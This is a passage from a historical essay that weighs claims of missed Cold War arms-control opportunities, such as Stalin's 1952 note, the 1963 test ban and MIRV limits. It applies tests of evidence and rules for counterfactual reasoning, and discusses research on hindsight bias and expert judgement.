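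In their reply of 25 March, the Western governments insisted that free elections come first, once a UN commission had checked the conditions for them, and that the new government be free to choose its allies. On 9 April Moscow accepted elections but wanted the four occupying powers to supervise them. The Western governments signed their treaties with West Germany at the end of May, and the exchange of notes ended in September without a meeting.

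The Western archives, which opened first, showed that the Western governments and the West German chancellor, Konrad Adenauer, were more eager to complete their treaties than to find out what Stalin meant. In the 1980s the historian Rolf Steininger used these papers to argue that the West had missed a chance. Noel-Baker's argument about May 1955 is similar and relies on the same kind of evidence.

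The Soviet and East German files that opened after 1990 moved the debate the other way. In papers written before Moscow sent the note, Soviet diplomats recommended it as a way to rally West Germans against rearmament and embarrass the Western powers. Gerhard Wettig and Peter Ruggenthaler, who studied these files, concluded that Stalin expected a refusal and was using the offer as propaganda. On 7 April, two days before Moscow's second, more conciliatory note, Stalin told East German leaders that the Western powers would turn down any proposal. He told them to organise their own state and to treat the line between the two Germanies as a dangerous frontier.

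Some historians still disagree. Wilfried Loth holds that Stalin really wanted a united and neutral Germany. The conversation of 7 April does not refute him, since the West had refused two weeks earlier and Stalin may have been reacting to that. The papers from before March are harder to reconcile with Loth's view, and they fit what Moscow had wanted for years. *NATO in the Beholder's Eye* (Mastny 2002) traces Moscow's opposition to Western European blocs back to 1944 and describes its preference for vague friendship treaties that left the Soviet Union free to act.

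As with Open Skies, a propaganda motive does not rule out sincerity, so the files do not prove that a conference would have failed. But they remove most of the reason for thinking it would have succeeded. No other missed-opportunity claim about the early Cold War was weakened as much when the second set of archives opened.

### Three inspections or seven

Other countries can detect a nuclear explosion in the air from its debris, but they may detect an underground one only as a tremor. In the early 1960s, instruments could not always distinguish such a tremor from an earthquake. In the talks on a complete test ban, the Americans therefore wanted the right to visit the sites of some suspicious tremors every year. They asked for twenty visits a year in 1960 and had reduced that to seven by February 1963. In December 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would allow two or three.

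Part of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator, Arthur Dean, had told a Soviet diplomat that the United States would settle for about three inspections. Dean denied it. In April 1963 Khrushchev complained to the American editor Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three, and the Americans had then asked for more. By the summer he had withdrawn the offer.

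How much the four extra visits mattered depends on how many tremors there were to choose from. Suppose, for illustration, that seventy tremors a year remained unexplained, that ten of them were secret tests, and that the inspectors picked sites at random. Seven visits would have had a 68% chance of reaching at least one test, and three visits a 37% chance. Real inspectors would have done better because they would have started with the most suspicious tremors. A government might accept either risk, which is why several people at the time suggested five visits as a compromise.

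However, besides the number of inspections, the two sides had not settled how large an area the inspectors could search, who would choose them or how they would travel. American officials judged that Soviet worries were mainly military, since a foreign team in the countryside might also find targets. If the two sides had compromised on five visits, they would have faced these disputes next.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff opposed a complete test ban, and Kennedy's advisers doubted that two thirds of the Senate would approve one, even with seven inspections. The Senate approved the partial ban of 1963 by 80 votes to 19, but only after Kennedy promised to continue testing vigorously underground.

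This is still a stronger case than any of the three famous ones. Both leaders offered concessions on the disputed point, and the same governments signed a related agreement within months, so neither side can have preferred an unrestricted race in testing. Governments also took until 1996 to use another chance to sign a complete ban, which has still not entered into force. In the meantime they carried out well over a thousand underground tests, and used some of them to perfect the small warheads that made the next arms race possible.

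### Missiles with several warheads

During the 1960s American engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target, a technology usually known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). It is dangerous because it can give an advantage to whoever attacks first. Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying a silo. If each missile carries one warhead, a country that fires everything destroys 50 of the enemy's missiles and has none left, so attacking first is foolish. If each missile carries three, the country needs only 67 missiles to destroy all 100 and keeps 33 in reserve. Each side then has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too.

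When the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) began in November 1969, the United States had been flight-testing MIRVs, missiles that carry several independently targeted warheads, since 1968. The Soviet Union had not yet tested one. In April 1970 the Americans offered to ban flight tests and deployment if inspectors could visit Soviet sites. Their offer did not ban production, so the United States could have kept building a system it had already tested. The Soviet delegation proposed a ban on production and deployment, without inspectors, that would have allowed the flight tests its engineers still needed. Each government's terms protected its own position, and the negotiators dropped the subject.

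The Americans put the first multiple-warhead missiles into service that year, and the Soviet Union followed in 1974. At the end of 1974, Henry Kissinger, who had run Nixon's side of the talks, told reporters he wished he had thought through the implications of a world with such missiles more carefully in 1969 and 1970.

Workable terms probably existed. Flight tests are hard to hide, and a new missile needs many of them, so radar and other instruments could have monitored a test ban without inspectors. The time to agree on one was before the American tests finished, just as the time to stop the hydrogen bomb was before November 1952. But there is good evidence that the American government did not want a ban. *Negotiating Primacy* (Cameron, 2025), a study of later arms talks that also reviews SALT, describes two camps in Washington. The chief negotiator, Gerard Smith, and Secretary of State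 William Rogers supported limits on multiple warheads, while Defense Secretary Melvin Laird wanted to keep as much of the American lead as possible. Nixon privately doubted that mutual vulnerability created stability.

Kissinger came to want the ban after the Soviet Union had caught up, which is not evidence that anyone with the power to agree to one wanted it in 1970. He may also have misjudged who had gained from multiple warheads. According to Cameron, Soviet designers had trouble making their warheads accurate enough to destroy silos, which the Americans did not know. By 1980 the Soviet Union had 75% of its strategic warheads on land-based missiles, most of them in fixed silos, while the United States had 24% on land and half at sea in submarines. Multiple warheads therefore endangered the Soviet force more than the American one. Both countries were less safe, but in narrow military terms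 the United States had done well.

### The agreements they did sign

Failures alone cannot show what makes agreement possible, because the features they share may be just as common among successes. Two successes closely resemble the lost chances.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, where each side could detect explosions with its own instruments. It left out the complete ban's prohibition on underground tests, which would have required inspectors. Harriman, Kennedy's envoy, negotiated the treaty in Moscow in less than two weeks that July. It greatly reduced radioactive fallout but did not slow the arms race much, since the United States tested more often underground in the rest of the decade than it had above ground in the 1950s.

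The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 limited each side's missile defences to two sites, and a 1974 amendment cut this to one. Large radars take years to build, and satellites can photograph them. The treaty lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. The Interim Agreement signed with it froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile. As Cameron notes, the strategist Thomas Schelling recognised that a cap on launchers made the problem of multiple warheads worse, because it limited the number of targets while the number of warheads grew.

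In both cases, the two governments limited only what they could monitor from outside each other's borders. A full test ban would have required inspectors, so they banned atmospheric tests but not underground ones. They limited missile silos rather than warheads because satellites could count only the silos.

### Why thorough inspection is hard to accept

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, try to explain this pattern. Weapons are expensive, so two rivals who could reach the same settlement without them would both be better off. A state can let inspectors in to remove its rival's fear of cheating, which is the usual explanation for why rivals arm anyway. Coe and Vaynman argue that states often refuse because inspectors learn more than whether the state is complying. A team that checks an air base for banned bombers also learns how to attack the base.

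Under any deal, inspection must therefore be thorough enough that a cheat would probably get caught, but the inspecting side must not learn so much that it would gain by breaking the deal itself. If no level of inspection meets both requirements, no agreement is possible, even when both governments want one.

An invented example shows how narrow the space for a treaty can be. Suppose that a treaty saves two rivals 10 points between them, and one of them is tempted to build a weapon in secret. The attempt uses up 2 points, has a 20% chance of success, and is worth 40 if it succeeds, so it is worth 6 on average. If the attempt succeeds or inspectors detect it, the treaty ends and the tempted state loses its share of the savings. If inspectors would detect 75% of unsuccessful attempts, the chance of losing that share is 80%. The tempted state will stay honest only if its share is at least 7.5,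 since 80% of 7.5 is 6. That leaves 2.5 for the inspecting state. If the secrets its inspectors pick up are worth more than 2.5 to it in a war or an arms race, it will take them and break the treaty. Less thorough inspection would reveal fewer secrets, but if inspectors detected only 50% of unsuccessful attempts, the tempted state would need all 10 points to stay honest.

Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over the past two centuries.

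- Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in plain view. Limits on aircraft would have needed inspectors in factories, and Britain resisted them partly because they would have revealed how few weapons it had. One British minister referred to "the bareness of the cupboard".
- After the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq blocked inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces and from the office that handled his personal security. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but it feared that inspectors would help the United States to overthrow Saddam. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.
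- In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on missiles and bombers that required inspectors, and the talks failed. A similar agreement succeeded in 1972, after satellites had made inspectors unnecessary.

The best evidence comes from an exception, the 1987 treaty that abolished land-based intermediate-range missiles. These missiles were too small and mobile for satellites to track. The Americans at first demanded inspections "anytime anywhere", then realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. They replaced the demand with permanent monitoring of one missile plant on each side. A sensor at the Soviet plant's gate could distinguish a banned missile from a permitted one without revealing anything else about the permitted one. Soviet leaders decided that their generals opposed inspection mainly to hide incompetence. Once both sides thought that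 inspection was fairly safe, they signed. Nobody had offered Khrushchev such limited inspection in 1955 or 1963.

The theory explains the 1963 gap over inspections and Moscow's refusal of Open Skies well, but it explains the other candidates less well. Neither a pledge not to test hydrogen bombs nor a ban on testing multiple-warhead missiles needed inspectors, yet Washington made no offer in either case that Moscow might accept. Coe and Vaynman reply that a belief in nuclear superiority cannot by itself explain the absence of deals, because a government that wants superiority should still want it as cheaply as possible. That argument works for a treaty that lets the leader keep its lead, but a ban on the weapon in which it leads takes the lead away, and the other side would have to give up something else in return. Nobody in 1970 worked out what the Soviet Union could have given up.

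Jane Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), adds domestic politics to the explanation. According to the New Books Network's summary, uncertainty caused by a change of leader or by social unrest can open the way to an agreement between adversaries. This would make the months after Stalin's death in March 1953 more promising than anything in 1952. If the Americans had postponed their test by six months, as the Oppenheimer panel wanted, they could have made their offer to a new leadership. One of the new leaders, Georgy Malenkov, said in March 1954 that another world war would mean the end of civilisation. But no one in Washington in 1952 could have planned on a change of leadership.

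### Restraint or competition by other means?

Cameron questions whether even the successful treaties embodied the shared restraint that people who regret a lost chance usually assume the missed treaty would have had. His main subject is START I, the 1991 US-Soviet treaty that made the first large cuts in long-range nuclear weapons. The two countries declared in its preamble that strengthening strategic stability was in their mutual interest. Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin had worked out the idea of strategic stability in 1961. They wanted each side to keep forces that could survive an attack and strike back, so that neither would gain by striking first.

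Cameron argues that the Reagan and Bush administrations kept the vocabulary but changed its meaning. They described the large Soviet land-based missiles as destabilising and prioritised them for cuts. They described their own accurate new weapons and Reagan's planned missile defences as stabilising, and left the weapons largely unconstrained. Soviet negotiators wanted limits on advanced weapons and defences so that their country could still retaliate after an American first strike. On Cameron's reading, the final treaty followed the American conception and shifted the nuclear balance in favour of the United States.

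Cameron makes a strong case about what American officials were trying to do, but it is less clear that their aims make the treaty something other than restraint. Under Schelling and Halperin's own theory, large multiple-warhead missiles in fixed silos should also be cut, because they are both tempting to strike and good for striking first. A measure can serve both one side's advantage and the common safety. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) distinguishes disarmament, stability and advantage as purposes of arms control, and shows that the Nixon administration pursued all three in negotiating the 1972 treaty on missile defence.

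A historian judging a supposed lost chance should therefore look for terms that each government would have preferred to no treaty, even if both were still competing. Evidence that Washington wanted an advantage does not by itself show that a deal was impossible in 1952 or 1970. It rules out only terms that would have taken the advantage away and given nothing in return, as both the hydrogen bomb pledge and the multiple-warhead ban would have done.

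### Ranking the four claims

The table lists the claims from the strongest to the weakest, judged by the conditions that any missed opportunity has to meet.

| Claim | Workable terms | Moscow willing | Washington willing | Chance gone for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete test ban, 1963 | Nearly, but the rules for inspection were open | Yes at three visits, for a few months | Kennedy yes, the Senate doubtful | It returned in 1996, but the treaty is not in force |
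| Pledge not to test hydrogen bombs, 1952 | In outline | Unknown | No | Yes |
| Ban on multiple warheads, 1969–70 | Probably, as a ban on flight tests | Not on the terms offered | No | Mostly; a 1993 treaty banned them on land but never took effect |
| Stalin's offer on Germany, 1952 | No | Probably not | No | Germany reunited in 1990, inside NATO |

The test ban comes first because it is the only claim with real offers from both leaders that were close together. Even so, there was probably no missed chance. Generous estimates would be 90% for workable rules, 60% that Moscow would then have accepted five visits, 50% that the Senate would have ratified, 80% that the treaty would have lasted, and 90% that the loss was a lasting one. Multiplied together, these give a 19% probability of a missed chance.

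Ranking the hydrogen bomb pledge above the multiple-warhead ban is a closer call. There is more evidence about 1970, but it counts against the claim that a chance was lost, because each government's proposal would have left the other side worse off. The evidence about 1952 is thinner and doesn't show how the Soviets would have responded. The pledge also needed less from Washington, since Truman could have ordered a postponement without asking the Senate, as Eisenhower did with the test halt of 1958. If evidence emerged that Stalin had ruled out any limit on the hydrogen bomb, the pledge would rank below the multiple-warhead ban.

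The German offer ranks last, although it once had the most support. Historians know more about Soviet thinking on it than in the other three cases, and most of what they have learned counts against the idea that it was a lost chance. They have not yet tested the case for the complete test ban against an equally full set of Soviet records.

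## What evidence would show that a window was real?

Bowen read one paragraph of Khrushchev's 1955 speech as sincere, while Blavoukos and Bourantonis read it as propaganda. New records from Moscow will keep producing such disagreements unless historians decide in advance what a record would have to contain to count as evidence. For each of the five links in a missed-opportunity claim, they can name a document or event that would support the claim and another that would refute it. The link about workable terms needs two tests, because diplomats can write terms that nobody is able to check, so there are six tests in all.

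### Six tests

A historian needs private records from both sides to find out what each government wanted. The records would show that a window was real if, for example, one archive held a Soviet leadership decision listing terms it would sign and another held an American paper accepting the same terms. They would show that it was not real if the people in charge on either side privately preferred to keep arming, as Admiral Radford did in 1955. A propaganda motive alone does not rule out a real window.

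The Cuban missile crisis shows how far one-sided evidence can mislead. According to Lebow's *What's So Different about a Counterfactual?* (2000), former Kennedy officials and many scholars long believed that Khrushchev would not have sent the missiles if Kennedy had been more decisive beforehand. They had no evidence for this, but it became the conventional wisdom and influenced later decisions, including the intervention in Vietnam. Soviet evidence that came out under Gorbachev indicated that Khrushchev had overestimated Kennedy's resolve, and had sent the missiles secretly because he feared that the American navy would stop them. Even records from both sides may not be enough. Lebow and Janice Gross Stein worked in the archives of four countries and still found no hard evidence of the motives for some key decisions. This was partly because Khrushchev told different officials what they wanted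 to hear, so an order that his subordinates had to carry out is better evidence than a remark.

The terms must also date from the time. A draft counts if it reached someone with the power to accept it, but a bargain that first appears in a memoir or a scholar's article does not. The historian Niall Ferguson would admit only alternatives that people of the time considered and wrote down. Lebow thinks this is far too strict because it excludes accidents and impulsive decisions, and another historian, Paul Schroeder, wants scholars to examine options that leaders never saw. Lebow and Schroeder are right about history in general, but Ferguson's rule is nearly right for treaties. Accidents need no preparation, but governments can't sign inspection rules that nobody has drafted. The smaller bargain of 1955, without the nuclear ban and the closing of bases, fails for this reason.

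A proposed treaty counts as verifiable if the instruments of the day had already detected the activity it would have banned. Nuclear testing met this standard when the Americans detected the Soviet explosion of August 1949. A treaty fails the test if a party admitted that cheating could escape detection, as the Soviets did in May 1955. It also fails if scientists worked out the verification method only twenty years later, since the negotiators could not have relied on it. If the treaty needed inspectors, the historian should also look for a sign that the host could have accepted what they would learn, such as a general staff's list of sites it was willing to open.

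Support at home is easiest to judge when somebody counted votes. A count showing two thirds of the Senate in favour would be enough, as would written consent from the service chiefs or, in Moscow, a decision by the ruling body to overrule its generals. Kennedy's advisers doubted in 1963 that they had the Senate votes, so that case comes close to failing this test. When leaders never took up an option, the reason matters. Levy (2015), in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, would treat choosing it as a small change to history if they had overlooked it by accident, for instance because a message went astray. Choosing it would have been a much larger change if they had passed it over because they expected it to cost too much or to hurt them politically. In 1952, a pledge not to test hydrogen bombs would have been this larger kind of change, because Acheson heard the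 argument for it and would not fight a programme with so much support.

Evidence about compliance has to come from similar bargains and from each side's expectations about the future. Washington and Moscow both stayed in the 1972 treaty on missile defence for thirty years, which supports the view that they would have kept other limits they could monitor from space. A window would fail this test if one side had secretly planned, during the talks, to continue the banned work. It would also fail if a government had forecast that the treaty would leave it steadily weaker, because that government would have a reason to break the treaty early. Levy makes a similar point about 1914. Lebow argues that if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived, Russia's growing power would have pushed Germany into a defensive strategy by 1917, making war less likely. Levy replies that German leaders would have seen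 this coming and had even more reason to fight before it happened.

The last test is whether the window had an identifiable cause of closure, meaning a dated event after which the terms stopped working or one side stopped wanting them. The first hydrogen bomb test in November 1952 qualifies, but the end of a round of talks does not, because diplomats can start another. McGeorge Bundy, who thought that the United States had missed a chance in 1952, described a recurring opportunity when he commented on the American escalation in Vietnam after the 1965 attack on the United States base at Pleiku. He said that "Pleikus are like streetcars; if you miss one ..." If much the same bargain comes back in this way, the claim that there was a window fails.

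### How much a passed test proves

Most of these tests check for evidence that must exist if a claim is true. If there was a chance of a complete test ban in early 1963, Khrushchev must have been willing to let some inspectors in. If he had privately ruled out every visit, the claim would be false. His December 1962 letter offering two or three visits a year meets the requirement. But a leader who only wanted to look reasonable could have written the same letter, so it is weak evidence for the claim.

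Other evidence would be very unlikely to exist unless the claim were true. Khrushchev told Norman Cousins that he had persuaded his colleagues to accept three inspections. Minutes of a meeting where those colleagues debated the inspections and then agreed to them, with no foreigners present, would be evidence of this kind, because a government that was bluffing would have no reason to hold that discussion. Failing to find such minutes would weaken the claim only slightly, since the leaders may not have kept any.

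Political scientists call a search for the first kind of evidence a hoop test, because a claim must get through the hoop to remain under consideration, and a search for the second kind a smoking-gun test. Both are part of process tracing, the step-by-step reconstruction of how a decision came about, for which Bennett and Checkel (2014) set out best practices. To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose a historian starts by giving a claim a 20% chance of being true.

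- Evidence that a true claim must have turns up for 95% of true claims, but also for 50% of false ones. Finding it raises the 20% to 32%. Finding that it is missing cuts the figure to 2%.
- Evidence that only a true claim would have turns up for 20% of true claims and 1% of false ones. Finding it raises the 20% to 83%, and failing to find it lowers the figure only to 17%.

The figure of 17% assumes that such records rarely survive or that most archives are still closed. If the archives were open and a historian could expect to find the record for 80% of true claims, finding no record would cut the chance that a claim was true to 5%. This is why the opening of the Soviet and East German files weakened the claim about Stalin's offer on Germany so much, although no single document disproved it.

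A claim that passes all six tests is therefore still possible but not proved. To show that it is probable, a historian would normally need at least one record of the rarer kind, most likely of a private decision to accept specific terms.

### Rules for imagining what did not happen

Even with perfect archives, the claim that a window was real would still be partly counterfactual. *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics* (Tetlock and Belkin, 1996) proposed six rules for judging counterfactuals.

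1. Be clear about what changes and what follows from the change.
2. Keep the story consistent with itself, a property that philosophers call cotenability. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that without railways the American economy would have grown only slightly more slowly, partly because someone would have invented the car engine sooner. Jon Elster, a critic of the argument, objected that a country able to build cars could also have built railways.
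3. Change as few established facts as possible. This is the minimal-rewrite rule.
4. Rely on theories that are already well supported.
5. Rely on statistical patterns that are already well supported.
6. Make sure that the reasoning has consequences that someone can check in other, real cases. Tetlock and Belkin call this projectability.

Writers on arms control break the rule of clarity more often than any other. "If Washington had accepted the Soviet proposal of May 1955" could mean that Stassen agreed to keep talking, or that the Senate ratified the whole programme. The first is easy to imagine but would have changed little by itself, while the second would have changed a great deal but is very hard to imagine. A writer who moves from the first meaning to the second makes an important but implausible change seem plausible.

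The minimal-rewrite rule is the most useful of the six. Levy's examples of small changes include a failed assassination, a close election that goes the other way and a battle that either side could have won. He considers a rewrite better if the imagined event was more likely beforehand. A democratic Soviet Union in 1945 is a bad rewrite because whatever made the country democratic would have changed so much else that nobody could trace the effect on the Cold War. A small change also does not guarantee a different outcome. A few more valid ballots in Florida would have made Al Gore president in 2000, but the political scientist Frank Harvey argues that Gore would probably have invaded Iraq too. Similarly, Roosevelt could easily have taken Bohr's advice in 1944, but it is hard to know how Stalin would have responded.

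Lebow considers many such rules unrealistic and too restrictive. He points out that international relations has no generally accepted theories, so requiring counterfactuals to follow established theory would rule out nearly all of them. The theories that do exist deal mostly with large structures, such as whether states are democracies or how many great powers there are. A small change cannot alter these, so the demand for theory conflicts with the demand for a minimal rewrite. The most believable small changes, such as an illness, an accident or an undelivered message, fall outside any theory of politics. Lebow also rejects the political scientist James Fearon's rule that a counterfactual's cause and effect must lie close together in time and space. He says scholars could follow this rule only if they already knew how the change would work out, in which case they would not need the counterfactual.

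His own list has eight rules. Four are versions of Tetlock and Belkin's, covering clarity, consistency, minimal rewriting and theory, although on theory he asks only that scholars state their assumptions. A fifth, from later work by Tetlock, is a warning that long chains of events are improbable. The other three deal with side effects.

- Whatever makes the imagined change possible must not undercut it. Suppose a historian claims that President Nixon would have bombed the Cuban missile sites in 1962. For Nixon to be president, he had to win in 1960, and a President Nixon would probably have sent American forces to rescue the failing Bay of Pigs landing in 1961. With Castro overthrown, there would have been no missiles to bomb.
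- Causes are connected, so a historian should say what else would have changed.
- Later events may return history to its old course. Levy calls these redirecting counterfactuals, and Bundy's streetcar is one.

Claims about 1955 can break the first of these rules. Suppose a historian imagines that the American government was eager to abolish nuclear weapons. Khrushchev told his party that Moscow had dropped its old proposals because they let the West refuse and look reasonable. If Washington had been eager, he would have been under less pressure to make the offer of 10 May.

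Levy agrees that few laws of international relations exist, but would let scholars use limited generalisations that hold under particular conditions, supported by whatever evidence is available. He still requires that the reasoning be testable on other cases, since otherwise anyone could make up a principle to fit the case. Coe and Vaynman's argument about inspection meets this standard, because they tested it on three arms races. In *Squeezing Water out of Stones. On Historical Counterfactuals* (2020), a commentary on Tetlock and Belkin, Virmajoki doubts that such testing can settle much in the social sciences, because a prediction may fail through a fault in any of the assumptions behind it. Virmajoki would rather map the possible histories that each theory allows and accept that there will be several.

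How much of Lebow's criticism applies depends on the counterfactual's purpose. Lebow values counterfactuals mainly for opening people's minds to how easily events could have gone differently, and says that proof matters only if the aim is to test a proposition. "The powers could have had a treaty in 1955" is a proposition, and people who want to base policy on it need proof. The minimal-rewrite rule also matters more here than elsewhere. Virmajoki argues that a far-fetched change can still help explain an event, but that the rule is needed to show that the event could easily have gone another way. People who say that governments missed a chance are making that second kind of claim. Lebow is right, however, to relax the demand for established theory and statistics, because it would exclude good and bad claims alike.

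### Larson's case against mistrust

Larson's *Anatomy of Mistrust* makes the fullest argument that the two powers missed real chances. An earlier article, *Trust and Missed Opportunities in International Relations* (Larson, 1997), defined a missed opportunity as a situation with at least one alternative that the parties preferred, or would have preferred, to no agreement. Larson argues that states often fail to cooperate even when their preferences are compatible, because leaders misjudge each other's motives. Larson contrasts this view with two versions of realism, the school that explains world politics by states' pursuit of power and security. Hard-core realists think that states fail to agree because their interests conflict. Soft-core realists think that states are wary because there is no authority above them, but that they can cooperate as long as each reciprocates.

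The article compares three explanations of trust and distrust. The first is that prudent leaders look at the other side's interest in keeping an agreement and at its record. The second is that leaders encourage distrust of a foreign enemy to justify their own rule. The third, from social psychology, is that leaders who already distrust a rival dismiss its cooperative signals, and so never see the evidence that might change their minds.

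For the book, Larson picked five periods that might have been turning points:

- the two years after Stalin's death in 1953;
- Khrushchev's peace offensive, from the launch of the Sputnik satellite in 1957 to the U-2 incident of 1960;
- the Kennedy administration;
- the détente between Nixon and Brezhnev;
- the Gorbachev years.

Larson tests each case by comparing what the leaders wanted with how they read each other's offers, using newly available Soviet documents along with American sources and earlier histories. She finds that American leaders often refused to negotiate, even when the two sides' goals were compatible, because they feared a trap. She concludes that states need trust to manage their security together, though trust may not be enough.

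Some of Larson's periods produced agreements, including the partial test ban, the treaties of 1972 and the missile treaty of 1987, so a reader can compare failures with successes. But Larson chose the periods because they looked promising, so, like Bowen's nine signals, they can't show how often mistrust prevents an agreement. They also start in 1953 and therefore don't support claims about the Baruch Plan or the hydrogen bomb.

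Several reviewers praised the book. The *Political Science Quarterly* reviewer concluded that leaders who want trust in a hostile climate must first build a reputation for consistent conciliation. The *Choice* reviewer thought Larson had shown that the Cold War could have taken a different course, lasted for a different time or ended in another way. This is a much weaker claim than that a particular treaty was within reach, since almost any small change would have made the Cold War end a little differently. The historians Fursenko and Naftali, writing about the same years, give Larson some support. In the summary at Not Even Past, they argue that the two sides' frequent misreadings of each other made 1958 to 1962 the most dangerous period of the Cold War. But their argument is about the risk of war, and the misreadings that nearly start a war need not be the ones that prevent a treaty.

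The more serious objections come from scholars who attribute the same failures to something other than mistrust. Trachtenberg says Eisenhower's strategy depended on nuclear superiority, and Moscow would never have accepted a treaty that preserved it. Coe and Vaynman say inspectors learn too much about the country they inspect. Some evidence about individuals also counts against Larson. In 1955 Dulles believed the Soviets really wanted to limit the arms race, but he still did not want the negotiations.

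Larson could answer that fear of inspectors is itself mistrust, since a government that fully trusted its rival would not mind what the rival learned. That is true, but mistrust in so broad a sense would explain every failed negotiation between rivals. The two explanations imply different remedies. If Larson is right, a series of small agreements or unilateral concessions should make a treaty possible, because each side can then test the other's good faith at limited risk. If Coe and Vaynman are right, the powers need a way to check compliance that reveals less. The 1972 agreements support Coe and Vaynman's explanation, because they followed the arrival of satellites. The 1987 treaty fits both explanations, since relations had improved and the negotiators had also found a less intrusive kind of inspection.

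Larson's definition also covers less than the six tests do. It requires terms that both parties would have preferred to no agreement, but not that the terms would have lasted or that the chance never came back. Larson could be right about all five periods even if the world lost nothing in any of them that it could not recover.

### The tests applied

In the table, "doubtful" means the evidence is mixed, and "unknown" means the records that would decide the question have not come to light. One clear failure defeats a claim, however many other tests it passes. Most claims do well on the tests of when the terms were written and what closed the window, the two things campaigners usually cite. They do worst on what governments wanted and what they could get approved at home, which only private records can show.

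| Test | Baruch Plan, 1946 | Soviet proposal, May 1955 | Open Skies, 1955 | Complete test ban, 1963 | Hydrogen bomb pledge, 1952 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both governments wanted it | Fails | Fails in Washington | Fails in Moscow | Doubtful | Fails in Washington, unknown in Moscow |
| Terms date from the time | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, with gaps | Passes in outline |
| Each side could check | Doubtful | Fails | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
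| Support at home | Doubtful | Fails | Doubtful | Doubtful | Fails |
| Reasons to expect compliance | Doubtful | Fails | Doubtful | Passes | Unknown |
| Identifiable cause of closure | Passes | Doubtful | Passes | Doubtful | Passes |
| Size of the rewrite | Large | Large | Large | Small, except in the Senate | Moderate in Washington, unknown in Moscow |
| Whole claim | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | Very unlikely | About one in five | Unlikely |

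## How well can experts judge what would have happened?

The one-in-five estimate for a complete test ban in 1963 is the product of five guesses. Three of them concern things that never happened: Moscow accepting five inspections a year, the Senate ratifying the treaty, and both sides keeping it. Raising every guess by ten percentage points makes the estimate 38%, and lowering every guess by ten makes it 9%. Two well-informed historians could easily differ by that much, and archives can't show how the Senate would have voted on a treaty it never received. Psychologists have studied judgements of this kind since the 1970s. More recently, researchers have found a way to check whether some of them are right, by asking about simulated worlds that a computer can run a second time with something changed.

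### Knowing the ending

In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people a short account of an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Some people read only the account. He also told the others how the war had ended, but gave different groups different endings. People who weren't told an ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. Being told that the Gurkhas had won raised the average estimate for that outcome from 21% to 38%.

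In another test, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students before President Nixon's 1972 visits to Beijing and Moscow how likely various results were, such as a meeting between Nixon and Mao. Later they asked the same students to recall their answers. Most remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had for events they believed had happened. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once it is known.

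Hindsight bias is likely to make historians too sceptical about missed opportunities. They know that the talks of 1946 and 1963 failed, so failure looks more likely to them than it would have at the time. But hindsight can also make leaders look more careless than they were. A campaigner who knows how large the arsenals became may assume that Truman could have foreseen it in 1946.

### Answers that follow from a theory

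Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who has tested political experts since the 1980s, asked specialists whether a milder communism would have followed if the party had removed Stalin around 1930, and whether the Cold War would have ended early if Georgy Malenkov had won the struggle to succeed Stalin. *Theory-Driven Reasoning about Plausible Pasts and Probable Futures in World Politics* (Tetlock, 2002) reports that the answers tended to follow the experts' general outlook more than the facts of each episode. Conservatives, who thought the Soviet system itself produced repression and hostility, mostly doubted that a change of leader would have mattered. Liberals found the alternatives easier to believe. The pattern was strongest among experts who liked simple explanations and settled answers.

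A correlation like this does not prove bias, since a scholar could become conservative by studying Soviet history. Tetlock therefore also ran experiments. He asked specialists to imagine that researchers had found new documents in the Kremlin archives, and varied whether the documents supported or contradicted the specialist's view. The specialists were more inclined to doubt the documents' authenticity, how the researchers had selected them, and the researchers' motives when the documents contradicted their view, though these doubts are reasonable for any Soviet document. Opening an archive may therefore settle fewer arguments than one would hope.

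In a 1998 article, Tetlock found that experts were more willing to accept claims of near misses, events that almost went another way, when the claims protected their theories. Those who believed that nuclear deterrence reliably keeps the peace tended to dismiss stories of how close the superpowers had come to war. But experts whose own forecasts had failed were quick to find a near miss that excused them. For example, those who had expected Soviet hard-liners to hold on to power could say that the coup of August 1991 had nearly succeeded.

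Some counterfactuals are still fairly safe. *Tetlock and Counter-factual History*, a blog post replying to Tetlock, points to strong, specific evidence that Lenin's followers would not have overthrown the Russian government by force if he had died in early 1917. The writer, who has studied the period for decades, knows of no other party that seriously considered such a coup. The example works because the coup depended on one person. For a treaty to have been within reach, several people in two countries would have had to act differently, so evidence about any one of them is not enough.

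### Imagining the alternatives in detail

An obvious remedy for fixed ideas is to have experts imagine other outcomes. Tetlock tried this with Richard Ned Lebow in a set of studies published in 2001. In one, they asked experts on the Cuban missile crisis to estimate, for successive days of the crisis, the probabilities of a peaceful ending and of a more violent one. The two should add up to 100%. For some experts, they split the violent ending into separate possibilities, depending on whether the fighting stayed around Cuba and whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

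Breaking the outcomes down into specific scenarios made the experts more open to other outcomes, but it also made them inconsistent, because their probabilities now added up to more than 100%. With invented numbers, an expert might give peace 70% and violence 30%, but then give four kinds of violence 15%, 12%, 10% and 8% when asked about them one at a time. Those four add up to 45%, which brings the total with peace to 115%. Each scenario seems more likely once someone has described it, and the expert does not lower the estimate for peace to make room.

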